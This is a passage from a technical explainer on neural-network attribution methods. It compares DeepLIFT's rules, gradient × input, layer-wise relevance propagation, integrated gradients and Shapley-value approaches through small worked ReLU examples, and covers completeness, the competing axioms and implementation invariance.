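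DeepLIFT gives each feature a contribution of 0.5. The sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the Rescale rule gives a multiplier of 1/2. The weights from each feature to the ReLU and from the ReLU to the output are both −1, so the minus signs cancel. The zero gradient is that of the ReLU itself, although the 2017 paper at one point places it between the ReLU and the output, where the slope is −1.

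It is a mistake to read the zero gradient as a contribution, but it is still correct locally, because a slight change to either feature would have no effect. Even setting one feature back to 0 would leave the output at 1, just as destroying one of two redundant motifs can leave a DNA network's prediction unchanged.

Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two variants of the gradient, fail on this network even before it saturates because they discard negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass. At (0.3, 0.3), the output has risen to 0.6 and both ordinary gradients are 1. But the signal that reaches the ReLU from the output is −1, so both variants discard it and give each feature a score of zero.

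Saturation remains a standard objection to plain gradients. For example, *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) names it as a weakness of saliency maps.

The second example is a single ReLU with a threshold at 10, y = ReLU(x − 10). With a reference of 0, the scores around the threshold are these:

| x | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
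| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10.01 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 2 |

As x passes 10, the output barely changes, but gradient × input jumps from 0 to about 10. DeepLIFT's score rises smoothly with the output because x is the only feature. With several features, DeepLIFT's scores can also jump, for example when the reference puts a ReLU exactly at its bend.

At x = 10.01, gradient × input gives x a score of 10.01, although the output is only 0.01. The difference of −10 comes from the bias, which gets no score.

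### Gradient × input and the effect of biases

The two-ReLU network from the worked example shows the same problem with more than one feature. It computes

y = 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 3

Both ReLUs are active at the input (2, 1). The gradient is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 for x₁ and 2 + 1 = 3 for x₂, and gradient × input gives scores of 2 and 3. They add up to 5, but the output rises by only 3, from 3 to 6.

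The gap of 2 comes from the hidden bias. Near (2, 1), the network computes x₁ + 3x₂ + 1, where the final 1 combines the output bias of 3 with −2 from the hidden bias. At (0, 0), this formula would give an output of 1, and so a rise of 5. But the first ReLU switches off between the two points, so the hidden bias no longer lowers the output, which is 3 at (0, 0). The output bias adds 3 at both points, so it cancels in the difference.

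The same reasoning works for any ReLU network. At an input x, the output is

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + b(x)

where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient with respect to feature i and b(x) is the combined effect of all the biases that reach the output at x. At the all-zeros input, only the biases are left, so f(0) = b(0). Gradient × input therefore misses the correct total by b(0) − b(x), which is 3 − 1 = 2 in the example. The scores add up correctly if the biases have the same combined effect on the input as on the reference.

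Shrikumar and colleagues point out that gradient × input implicitly uses a reference of zeros, so this calculation does too. For another reference, the user can multiply the gradient by each feature's change instead of its value. The scores then sum exactly to the change in output only if that change is the same as if the output were linear between the two points.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) rewrites fourteen attribution methods in terms of Taylor expansions, which approximate a function near a point by a polynomial. Gradient × input keeps only the first-order (linear) terms, so it ignores curvature and interactions between features. A ReLU network has no Taylor expansion at its bends, so the analysis uses networks with a smooth approximation of the ReLU.

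#### Networks without biases

If a ReLU network has no biases, b(x) is always zero and gradient × input satisfies completeness exactly. Scaling the input by a positive number scales every weighted sum by the same number, so no ReLU switches on or off between the all-zeros reference and the input. The gradient is therefore constant along the line between them, and multiplying it by the input gives the whole change in output. The method's failures on the saturating network and the threshold unit both depend on a bias.

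Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, turned this into a way to get cheap attributions. They trained three well-known image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases, then compared gradient × input with integrated gradients on each. Accuracy here means that the correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring ones:

| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without biases | Difference between the methods, with biases | Difference between the methods, without biases |
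|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The differences are averages, expressed relative to the size of the scores. Gradient × input is a poor substitute for integrated gradients in ordinary networks. In networks without biases, the two methods agree except for small differences, which Hesse and colleagues attribute to the numerical approximation of integrated gradients.

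Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points. But the user has to train a new network, so this does not help explain an existing one. A network without biases also outputs 0 for an all-zeros input, whatever the task. Hesse and colleagues warn that this could be a problem in some applications, and that a reference other than zeros might suit some tasks better.

The result covers leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope below zero, as well as average and max-pooling, but not sigmoids. Hesse and colleagues also prove a more general version for functions whose output scales by αᵏ when the input scales by α. Gradient × input then gives k times the scores of integrated gradients. A product of two features has k = 2, so ordinary gradients count the change in the product twice when both features start from zero. For x₁²x₂, where k = 3, gradient × input gives 2x₁²x₂ to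 x₁ and x₁²x₂ to x₂, and integrated gradients gives each feature a third as much.

#### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) looks like a very different method, because its rules never mention a gradient. But in the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues showed that its basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input in ReLU networks. The rule divides the relevance of each neuron j among its inputs i in proportion to their weighted activations:

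Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here R is relevance, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, and zⱼ is the weighted sum of neuron j's inputs plus its bias.

The backward pass starts with the output t, whose relevance is its own value. A neuron j in the last hidden layer, with a weight of wⱼ to the output, gets (aⱼwⱼ / t) · t = aⱼwⱼ, so t cancels. In the next step, its relevance aⱼwⱼ is divided by zⱼ. An active ReLU passes its input on unchanged, so aⱼ equals zⱼ and these cancel too:

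Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼwⱼ

The sum includes only active neurons, since an inactive ReLU has an activation of 0 and receives no relevance. The same cancellation happens at each earlier layer. Each feature's relevance is therefore its value times the gradient, which is the sum, over all active paths to the output, of the product of the weights along each path.

In the two-ReLU network, the output's relevance of 6 splits into 4 for the first ReLU, −1 for the second and 3 for the output bias. The first ReLU's 4 splits into 4 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and −2 for the hidden bias. The second ReLU's −1 splits into −2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. In total, x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets 3, the same as with gradient × input, and the remaining 1 goes to the biases.

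The equivalence assumes that ε, the small constant LRP adds to denominators to avoid dividing by zero, is negligible. It also applies only to this rule, and LRP has others, including one that treats positive and negative contributions separately. The preprint states the result for all piecewise linear nonlinearities, which is too broad. For example, a unit that rises with a slope of 1 up to z = 1 and then stays flat has a gradient of 0 at z = 2, but LRP still passes back a factor of 1/2.

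Ancona and colleagues explain that LRP replaces the slope of each nonlinearity f with the ratio f(z)/z. For a ReLU, this ratio equals the slope, but for a sigmoid it can be far larger. At z = 0.01, the sigmoid is about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, although the slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25. In their tests on handwritten digits, LRP concentrated its scores on a few pixels when the network used sigmoids. DeepLIFT avoids this because its multiplier approaches the ordinary slope when the nonlinearity's input is close to its reference value.

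LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule if the network has no biases, its nonlinearities pass through the origin, and the reference is all zeros. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input, LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all agree with a zero reference. Most networks have biases, so the choice between these methods matters.

### Why integrated gradients satisfies completeness

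Integrated gradients uses the gradient at every point between the reference x⁰ and the input x, so it can detect a ReLU that switches on or off along the way. The score of feature i is

Cᵢ = Δxᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

with the gradient taken at the point x⁰ + αΔx. When α is 0, this point is the reference, and when α is 1, it is the input. The integral is the average gradient along the line.

The proof of completeness follows the output along this line. Let F(α) = f(x⁰ + αΔx). As α increases, every feature changes at the constant rate Δxᵢ, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

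F′(α) = Σᵢ Δxᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of a rate of change is the total change, just as the integral of a car's speed is the distance that it has traveled. Therefore

Σᵢ Cᵢ = ∫₀¹ F′(α) dα = F(1) − F(0) = Δt

The output must be continuous for this to work. Sundararajan and colleagues allow the gradient to jump at isolated places, so networks made of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling qualify. If the line runs along a bend, as the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does for ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the scores depend on the slope the software uses there, as DeepLIFT's scores do.

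The proof fails if the output itself jumps. Suppose a bank's model adds 1 to a loan's risk score once the balance passes $10,000. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients gives the balance a score of zero, even if a change in balance raised the risk score by 1. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) warns that the systems banks use for regulatory and accounting forecasts often sort balances and other continuous quantities into buckets in this way. It also notes that two forecast runs may contain different loans, in which case the points between them may not describe any valid loan book.

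#### One layer of nonlinearities

In the two-ReLU network, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α). The sum inside the first ReLU is 3α − 1, so this ReLU is off for the first third of the line and on for the rest. The sum inside the second is α, so it is on throughout. The gradients are therefore

| Part of the line | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First third | −1 | 1 |
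| Last two thirds | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1/3 | 7/3 |

Multiplying the averages by the changes of 2 and 1 gives scores of 2/3 and 7/3, the same as DeepLIFT's.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule agree here because they use the same average slopes. The inputs change at a constant rate along the line from the reference to the actual input, and so does any weighted sum of them. A ReLU's average slope along the line therefore equals its average slope between the reference and actual values of its input, which is the Rescale multiplier. If everything after the ReLUs is a weighted sum, both methods combine these slopes with the same weights. The argument holds for any network with one layer of single-input nonlinearities, including sigmoids. Deng and colleagues prove the corresponding result for one layer of a deeper network and conclude that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is a layer-by-layer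 version of integrated gradients.

#### Several layers

With two or more layers, the methods can disagree. Take the network

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1)

with the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1. The sum inside each ReLU goes from −1 to 1, so both Rescale multipliers are 1/2. DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.5 and x₂ a score of 1 × 1/2 = 0.5.

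On the straight line, the inner ReLU switches on halfway, and the outer one switches on two thirds of the way. The gradient with respect to each feature is 1 in the last third and 0 before that, so it averages 1/3. Integrated gradients therefore gives 0.67 to x₁ and 0.33 to x₂.

The difference has two causes. First, the path from x₁ passes through both ReLUs, and the outer one is on only when the inner one is. The average of the product of their slopes is 1/3, but DeepLIFT multiplies their separate averages and gets 1/4. Second, the sum inside the outer ReLU changes faster once the inner ReLU is on, so it covers half of its range in the last third of the line. DeepLIFT gives the outer ReLU a slope of 1/2 because it averages over that range, while integrated gradients averages along the line.

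Both sets of scores add up to 1, so completeness is no reason to prefer either one. Integrated gradients scores depend only on the function the network computes, a property called implementation invariance, while DeepLIFT's scores can also depend on how the layers compute it.

In Ancona and colleagues' tests on networks without products, the two methods usually stayed close, especially in simple models.

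### The error from a limited number of steps

Software rarely computes the integral exactly. It averages the gradient at m points on the line, so the scores add up only approximately, even if the software handles every operation correctly.

In the two-ReLU network, ten points at the midpoints of ten equal steps have α = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Three of them lie in the first third of the line, where the gradients are −1 and 1, and seven lie beyond it, where they are 1 and 3. The averages are 0.4 and 2.4, so the scores are 0.8 and 2.4. Their total is 3.2 instead of 3. Other numbers of steps give other errors:

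| Midpoint steps | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 2.34 | 3.02 |

Three steps happen to give an exact result here because exactly one of the three points lies in the first third. Using more steps lowers the maximum possible error, but can still increase the actual error.

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives an upper limit on the error when the gradient changes smoothly. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance and the line has length D, averaging the gradient at the right-hand ends of m equal steps misses the correct total by at most LD²/(2m). This formula doesn't apply to ReLU networks, where the gradient jumps, but each jump affects only the step in which it occurs, so the limit still shrinks in proportion to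 1/m. In the two-ReLU network with midpoint steps, the limit is 3/m, or 0.3 for ten steps.

The completeness error is the gap between the sum of the scores and the output's difference-from-reference. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) gives a theorem that this gap equals the numerical error in the integral of all features together, and uses it to justify the completeness error as a measure of numerical accuracy.

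However, the theorem covers only the sum, and errors in individual scores can cancel. For y = ReLU(3x₁ − 1) − ReLU(3x₂ − 1) from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the exact scores are 2 and −2, but ten midpoint steps give 2.1 and −2.1. Both scores are off by 5%, but the completeness error is zero, as it is for any number of steps.

#### How recent papers measure it

Some recent papers therefore also check the individual scores. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining Earth-system models, reports the completeness error as a percentage of the change in the prediction, along with the correlation between the scores from m steps and those from 2m. The two checks complement each other because the sum can show that all the scores are too large by the same factor, which the correlation can't detect. The paper ran both checks on 50 random targets and on the 50 with the largest prediction errors. With four steps,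 completeness still varied considerably.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides the output's change among 16,384 paths through a network instead of among the input features. A single path's contribution has no exact formula, so the paper used a run with 512 steps as the standard. On 1,012 images, the completeness error was already below 1% of the output's change with eight steps, the fewest tested. The paper still used 64 steps, which gave lists of the most important paths that overlapped by more than 90% with those from 512 steps on the vast majority of images.

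A percentage error can mislead when the output hardly changes, because even a tiny error is then large relative to the change. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address this on synthetic data by dividing the sum of all absolute errors by the sum of all absolute changes in output, so that one near-zero change can't dominate. On biological data, where near-zero changes are more common, they report only absolute errors.

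In their tests, the error also depended on the model. On the synthetic data, integrated gradients had a relative error of less than 0.00001%, but the model was a linear regression. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so a single step would have been enough and only rounding errors remained. On a neural network that predicted from 6,941 genes whether a cell had been exposed to interferon-β, the median absolute error was 0.0033. Michiels and colleagues' own variant, which takes causal links between genes into account, had a median error of 0.0675 on the same network. They consider an error of this size unlikely to matter because their tests use only the ranking of the genes.

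### Cost and generality

DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while the computation for integrated gradients depends on the number of steps. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* notes that M steps take about M times as much computation as one gradient, however many features there are. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues gave a range of 20 to 300 gradient computations per explanation. Hesse and colleagues found that the scores converged after about 128 steps on their image networks.

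The difference grows when users average over several references. *XU-RS* (2026) applied integrated gradients to a language model with 128 references, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradient computations, not counting earlier calculations and checks. Using 2,048 points for every reference would have taken 262,144, but nobody ran that version, so its accuracy is unknown. DeepLIFT would need one backward pass per reference, or 128 in total, if the software had a suitable rule for every operation in the model.

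The extra computation may hardly matter for a single prediction, because the gradients at different points don't depend on one another and a computer can process them in batches. It matters more when a program computes attributions repeatedly, for instance to discourage a network from relying on certain features during training. Hesse and colleagues measured how long such training takes for ResNet-50 with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that randomly samples references and points on the lines between them and the input. With 32 samples, training took about 130 times as long as with a single gradient on a network without biases.

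Integrated gradients works with any operation that has an ordinary gradient, so it needs no special rules for products, attention or normalization. For the product ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) at (3, 2), it gives 8/3 to x₁ and 4/3 to x₂, which add up to the correct total of 4. DeepLIFT's product rule splits that total equally between x₁ and x₂.

If integrated gradients scores don't sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, the user can increase the number of steps and see whether the gap shrinks. DeepLIFT has no such steps, so the user has to look for a missing rule instead.

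## Equal totals, different shares

Multiplying all the scores by the same number is an easy way to correct their total, but it adds no information about the features' roles because each feature's share stays the same. On the two-ReLU network, y = 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 3, gradient × input gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 3 at the input (2, 1), but the output rises by only 3 from the reference (0, 0). Multiplying both scores by 3/5 gives 1.2 and 1.8, which add up to 3 and so satisfy summation-to-delta. x₁ still gets 40% of the total and x₂ 60%, whereas DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and integrated gradients both give them 22% and 78%.

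### One equation for many unknowns

Summation-to-delta is a single equation, however many features there are. With two features, we can pick any score for x₁ and give the rest of the total to x₂. With an image of 784 pixels, we can choose 783 of the scores freely. Deng and colleagues start from the observation that there are infinitely many ways to divide one number among several features, so an attribution method needs a further reason for choosing one of them.

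One such reason is linearity. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores should be the sums of theirs. Scaled gradient × input doesn't have this property. For 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), gradient × input gives 4 and 2. Scaling them to sum to 4, the rise in output, gives 8/3 and 4/3. For −ReLU(x₁ − x₂), gradient × input gives −2 and 1, which already have the right sum. Adding the scores for the two parts gives 2/3 and 7/3, but the scaled scores for the full model are 1.2 and 1.8.

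These are DeepLIFT's scores because the Rescale rule scales contributions separately at each ReLU, whereas scaling the final scores applies one factor to the whole network.

### Dividing the credit for a minimum

Methods that pass the linearity test can still disagree. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that computes the smaller of two inputs:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

Suppose a workshop has i₁ pairs of wheels and i₂ frames, and the output is the number of bicycles it can build. The reference is an empty workshop, (0, 0). With three pairs of wheels and one frame, the input is (3, 1) and the output rises from 0 to 1.

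Under the Rescale rule, the ReLU has a multiplier of 1 because its input and output both rise from 0 to 2. The wheels contribute 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. The frame contributes −1 to the difference i₁ − i₂, and the minus sign in front of the ReLU turns this into +1. The scores are therefore (0, 1). Integrated gradients gives the same scores. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the number of wheels is three times the number of frames, so the output equals i₂ and the gradient is always (0, 1).

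The Shapley value instead splits the credit equally. If the wheels come first, the frame completes the bicycle and gets the credit. If the frame comes first, the wheels get the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5).

The case for (0, 1) is that frames are the bottleneck. The workshop could lose a pair of wheels and still build its bicycle, and if it scaled all its stocks up or down together, the number of frames would always determine the output. The case for (0.5, 0.5) is that neither stock can produce a bicycle without the other. Shrikumar and colleagues consider (0, 1) misleading because it hides the role of the larger input. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function at (1, 3) and find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. An owner deciding what to order next can use (0, 1) because it identifies the bottleneck, but (0.5, 0.5) is better for explaining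 how the bicycle came about because it includes the wheels.

The equal split has the advantage of being stable under small changes in the inputs. At (1.01, 1), the Rescale rule and integrated gradients give all the credit to i₂, and at (1, 1.01) they give it all to i₁, though the output is 1 at both points. The Shapley value stays at (0.5, 0.5). It depends only on the model's outputs for combinations of actual and reference values, so it can't jump unless one of those outputs does.

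### The RevealCancel rule

Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule for cases like this one, where a positive and a negative contribution meet at a nonlinearity. Let z⁰ be the reference value of the input to a nonlinearity f. Let Δz⁺ be the sum of the positive contributions to that input and Δz⁻ the sum of the negative ones. RevealCancel measures the effect of each part on the output y, once before the other part has arrived and once after, and takes the average:

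Δy⁺ = ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰)] + ½ [f(z⁰ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z⁰ + Δz⁺)]

The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δz⁺ for the positive part and Δy⁻/Δz⁻ for the negative part.

In the bicycle example, z⁰ = 0, the wheels supply Δz⁺ = 3 and the frame supplies Δz⁻ = −1:

| Order | Effect of the +3 | Effect of the −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive part first | ReLU(3) − ReLU(0) = 3 | ReLU(2) − ReLU(3) = −1 | 2 |
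| Negative part first | ReLU(2) − ReLU(−1) = 2 | ReLU(−1) − ReLU(0) = 0 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The wheels contribute 3 directly and −2.5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0.5. The frame contributes −0.5 to the ReLU's output, which becomes 0.5 because that output is subtracted. The rule keeps the correct total because the two effects, applied in either order, add up to the full change in the nonlinearity's output from its reference value.

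#### When cancellation is only noise

RevealCancel can also assign contributions where the user would prefer none. Suppose a motif detector computes ReLU(z − 5), so it fires only when z exceeds 5. On the reference, z is 0. On the actual sequence, some letters add 6 and others subtract 4, so z is 2 and the detector outputs 0. The Rescale rule gives the detector a multiplier of 0 and passes nothing back to the letters. But the +6 alone would have raised the output to 1, so RevealCancel assigns +0.5 to the positive part and −0.5 to the negative part. These cancel in the total but still appear in the scores of individual letters.

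The arithmetic is the same as for the bicycle, but the conclusion is the opposite. If the letters resemble a motif only by chance, a response of zero is correct and the extra scores are noise. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer the Rescale rule when a sum below the threshold is meaningless. Which rule is better depends on what the neuron detects, and comparing totals doesn't help because both rules preserve the total.

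### From DeepLIFT to Shapley values

RevealCancel computes exact Shapley values for a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part. A real neuron can have hundreds of inputs, and the rule divides each part among them in proportion to their contributions. It therefore only approximates the Shapley values of the inputs. On the two-ReLU network, four methods now give four different answers, or five methods if we count integrated gradients, which agrees with the Rescale rule:

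| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, scaled | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Rescale rule, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| RevealCancel rule | 1.17 | 1.83 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The Shapley value comes from four runs of the network, which outputs 3 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and 6 at (2, 1). Neither feature raises the output alone, so each gets half of the increase. RevealCancel treats the ReLU with the input x₁ + x₂ − 1 as the Rescale rule does, because both features increase that input. The two rules differ only at the other ReLU, where x₁ and x₂ change the input in opposite directions.

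Deng and colleagues work out how the methods divide joint effects in general. Suppose a layer's response contains the term x₁x₂x₃², where x₁ and x₃ push a neuron's sum up, x₂ pushes it down and the references are zero. The term's value is divided as follows:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale rule, integrated gradients | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| RevealCancel rule | 17% | 50% | 33% |
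| Shapley value | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Integrated gradients divides the term among the features in proportion to their exponents, and the Shapley value divides it equally. RevealCancel gives half to the positive side and half to the negative side, then divides each half in proportion to the exponents. In this example, that takes RevealCancel further from the Shapley value for x₂, although Deng and colleagues describe it as the closer of the two DeepLIFT rules to Shapley's division.

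Exact Shapley values are rarely practical for large inputs, because n features have 2ⁿ combinations of actual and reference values. A grayscale image of 100 by 100 pixels already has 10,000 features. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that many of these mixed inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the model's outputs on them could distort the scores.

#### What DeepSHAP computes

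In SHAP, the value of a set of features is the model's expected output when only those features are known. Lundberg and Lee show that DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values if the features are independent, the model is linear and the reference is the average input. They used this connection to develop DeepSHAP, which computes Shapley values for the small components of a network and combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule.

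A ReLU has only one input, so that input's Shapley value is the whole change in the ReLU's output, which is also what the Rescale rule assigns. But DeepSHAP can use exact Shapley values for each component and still not get exact values for the whole network. On the bicycle network, it gives (0, 1), while the exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5).

The benefit is clearer for components with several inputs, such as a maximum. Lundberg and Lee described such a case to 52 people recruited online. Three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the highest scorer. The rules for maxima in the 2016 preprint give him the full $5. The Shapley value gives the men $3, $2 and $0, since the second man would have earned $4 without the first. Lundberg and Lee report that the participants' own divisions of the money agreed much more closely with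 SHAP than with DeepLIFT.

They read this as support for Shapley values because they hold that a good explanation should match one given by a person who understands the model. But a story about three men dividing money prompts people to think about fairness, and they might not divide the output of a max-pooling layer the same way.

### Further axioms that single out one division

Another way to choose is to list requirements until only one method satisfies them all. Lundberg and Lee require local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that absent features get a score of zero. Consistency means that if switching on a feature always has at least as large an effect in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are on, then the feature's score must be at least as large in the second model. Among methods that assign one number to each feature, only the Shapley value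 meets all three requirements.

Accepting consistency means treating the model's behavior between the reference and actual values as irrelevant. For example, suppose the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (3, 1). The functions min(x₁, x₂) and x₁x₂/3 both give 0 at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 at (3, 1). Changing a feature from its reference value to its actual value has the same effects in both functions, so consistency requires the same scores for both. Integrated gradients violates consistency because it gives (0, 1) for the minimum and (0.5, 0.5) for the product.

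Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that other lists lead to integrated gradients. One combines completeness and linearity with three further requirements:

- Proportionality applies when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. The scores must then be proportional to the features' values.
- Affine scale invariance means that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores the same.
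- Non-decreasing positivity is the condition on negative scores that Lundstrom and colleagues added to repair the claim about path methods.

The Shapley value does not satisfy proportionality. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) depends only on the sum of its features, and at (2, 1) its output is 2. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, in proportion to the features. The Shapley value gives 1.5 and 0.5, because x₂ alone leaves the output at 0. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for investors in a common fund than for the features of a model.

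Sundararajan and colleagues had claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry, meaning that interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that Lerma and Lucas found counterexamples, in which the path follows the straight line when two features have equal values and bends away from it otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument by also requiring affine scale invariance, which excludes these counterexamples, at least among paths along which no feature's value reverses direction.

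Each list of axioms is satisfied by only one method, but which list to use is still an open question. Deng and colleagues suggest choosing by the application. For x₁³x₂ with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 2, the total to divide is 2,000. Integrated gradients assigns 1,500 to x₁, while the Shapley value assigns 1,000 to each feature. Deng and colleagues argue that if the features are sums paid in by investors, the larger investor deserves more, but if the features are neighboring pixels, equal shares make more sense.

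The example doesn't quite support the investor argument, because integrated gradients splits this term in proportion to the exponents, not the amounts. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 10, x₁ would still get three quarters. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single method is best, since no cost-sharing method has every desirable property.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues raised a different objection to DeepLIFT, aimed at its 2016 version. They hold that an attribution method should satisfy implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input should get the same scores. Their counterexample consists of these two networks:

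A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, both subtract 1 from it and the outer sums are equal. If x₁ is less than 1, neither outer sum can be positive, so both outputs are 0.

At (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. The Rescale rule gives the following:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Inner ReLU for x₁, input | 0 → 3 | −1 → 2 |
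| Its multiplier | 1 | 2/3 |
| Outer ReLU, input | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Its multiplier | 1/2 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Score of x₂ | 1 × (−1) × 1/2 = −0.5 | 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

In network A, the threshold of 1 is in the outer ReLU, so it reduces the scores of both features. In network B, it is in the inner ReLU and reduces only the score of x₁. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same scores. On the straight line from the reference to the input, both networks output 0 for the first half and have gradients of 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂ for the second, so the scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and 1 × (−1/2) = −0.5.

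The objection is stronger if a third network subtracts B's output from A's. Its output is 0 for every input, so neither feature has any effect. But DeepLIFT also subtracts B's scores from A's, which gives −0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. These scores add up to 0, as summation-to-delta requires, but they violate the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.

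Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure to the chain rule not holding for discrete gradients, which are ratios of finite changes. But the two sides of the inequality they print are equal, because the change in the middle quantity cancels. The chain rule therefore holds for these ratios when each neuron has one input. The failure arises when a neuron combines several inputs, because its average slope then depends on where the network's thresholds are.

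RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both A and B, the same as integrated gradients and the Shapley value. This doesn't make it implementation-invariant. The network ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1) computes the same function as

ReLU(x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(1 − x₂))

For the input (2, 1) and the reference (0, 0), both DeepLIFT rules give contributions of (0.5, 0.5) for the shorter version and (0.67, 0.33) for the longer one.

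#### The reply

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) gives the best answer to the objection. It concedes that rule-based methods violate the axiom, but points out that they explain a prediction as messages passing between neurons, so their results depend on the network's structure by design. Where this causes problems, users can first rewrite the network in a canonical form that computes the same function. For example, a convolution and the batch normalization after it are both linear after training, so a single layer can replace them.

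Merging linear layers makes no difference under the Rescale rule, because their multipliers are weights and combine correctly, but it can greatly change the scores under RevealCancel. Suppose the bicycle network contains an extra layer that multiplies i₁ − i₂ by 1 before it reaches the ReLU. By the 2017 formulas, this layer has one input with a positive change of 2, so all of its change counts as positive. RevealCancel then no longer treats the +3 and the −1 separately at the ReLU, and the scores go from (0.5, 0.5) back to (0, 1). Removing the redundant layer restores the scores to (0.5, 0.5).

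Canonization of this kind can't reconcile networks A and B, because they have no neighboring linear layers to merge and differ only in the position of a threshold. The other half of the reply still applies to them, and how convincing it is depends on what the user wants to explain. An engineer who asks how a particular network reached its output has reason to care where its thresholds are, while a biologist who uses the network to learn about DNA does not.

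Some rewritings of a network leave its DeepLIFT scores unchanged, such as reordering the neurons in a layer, or doubling all the weights and the bias that feed a ReLU and halving the weights that leave it. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that training could reach different parameters for the same function, but networks whose parameters differ only in these ways would get the same scores.

### The 2017 experiments

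Because the axioms conflict, Shrikumar and colleagues also compared the rules by experiment. They designed both tests so that some scores would be plainly more useful than others.

#### Turning one digit into another

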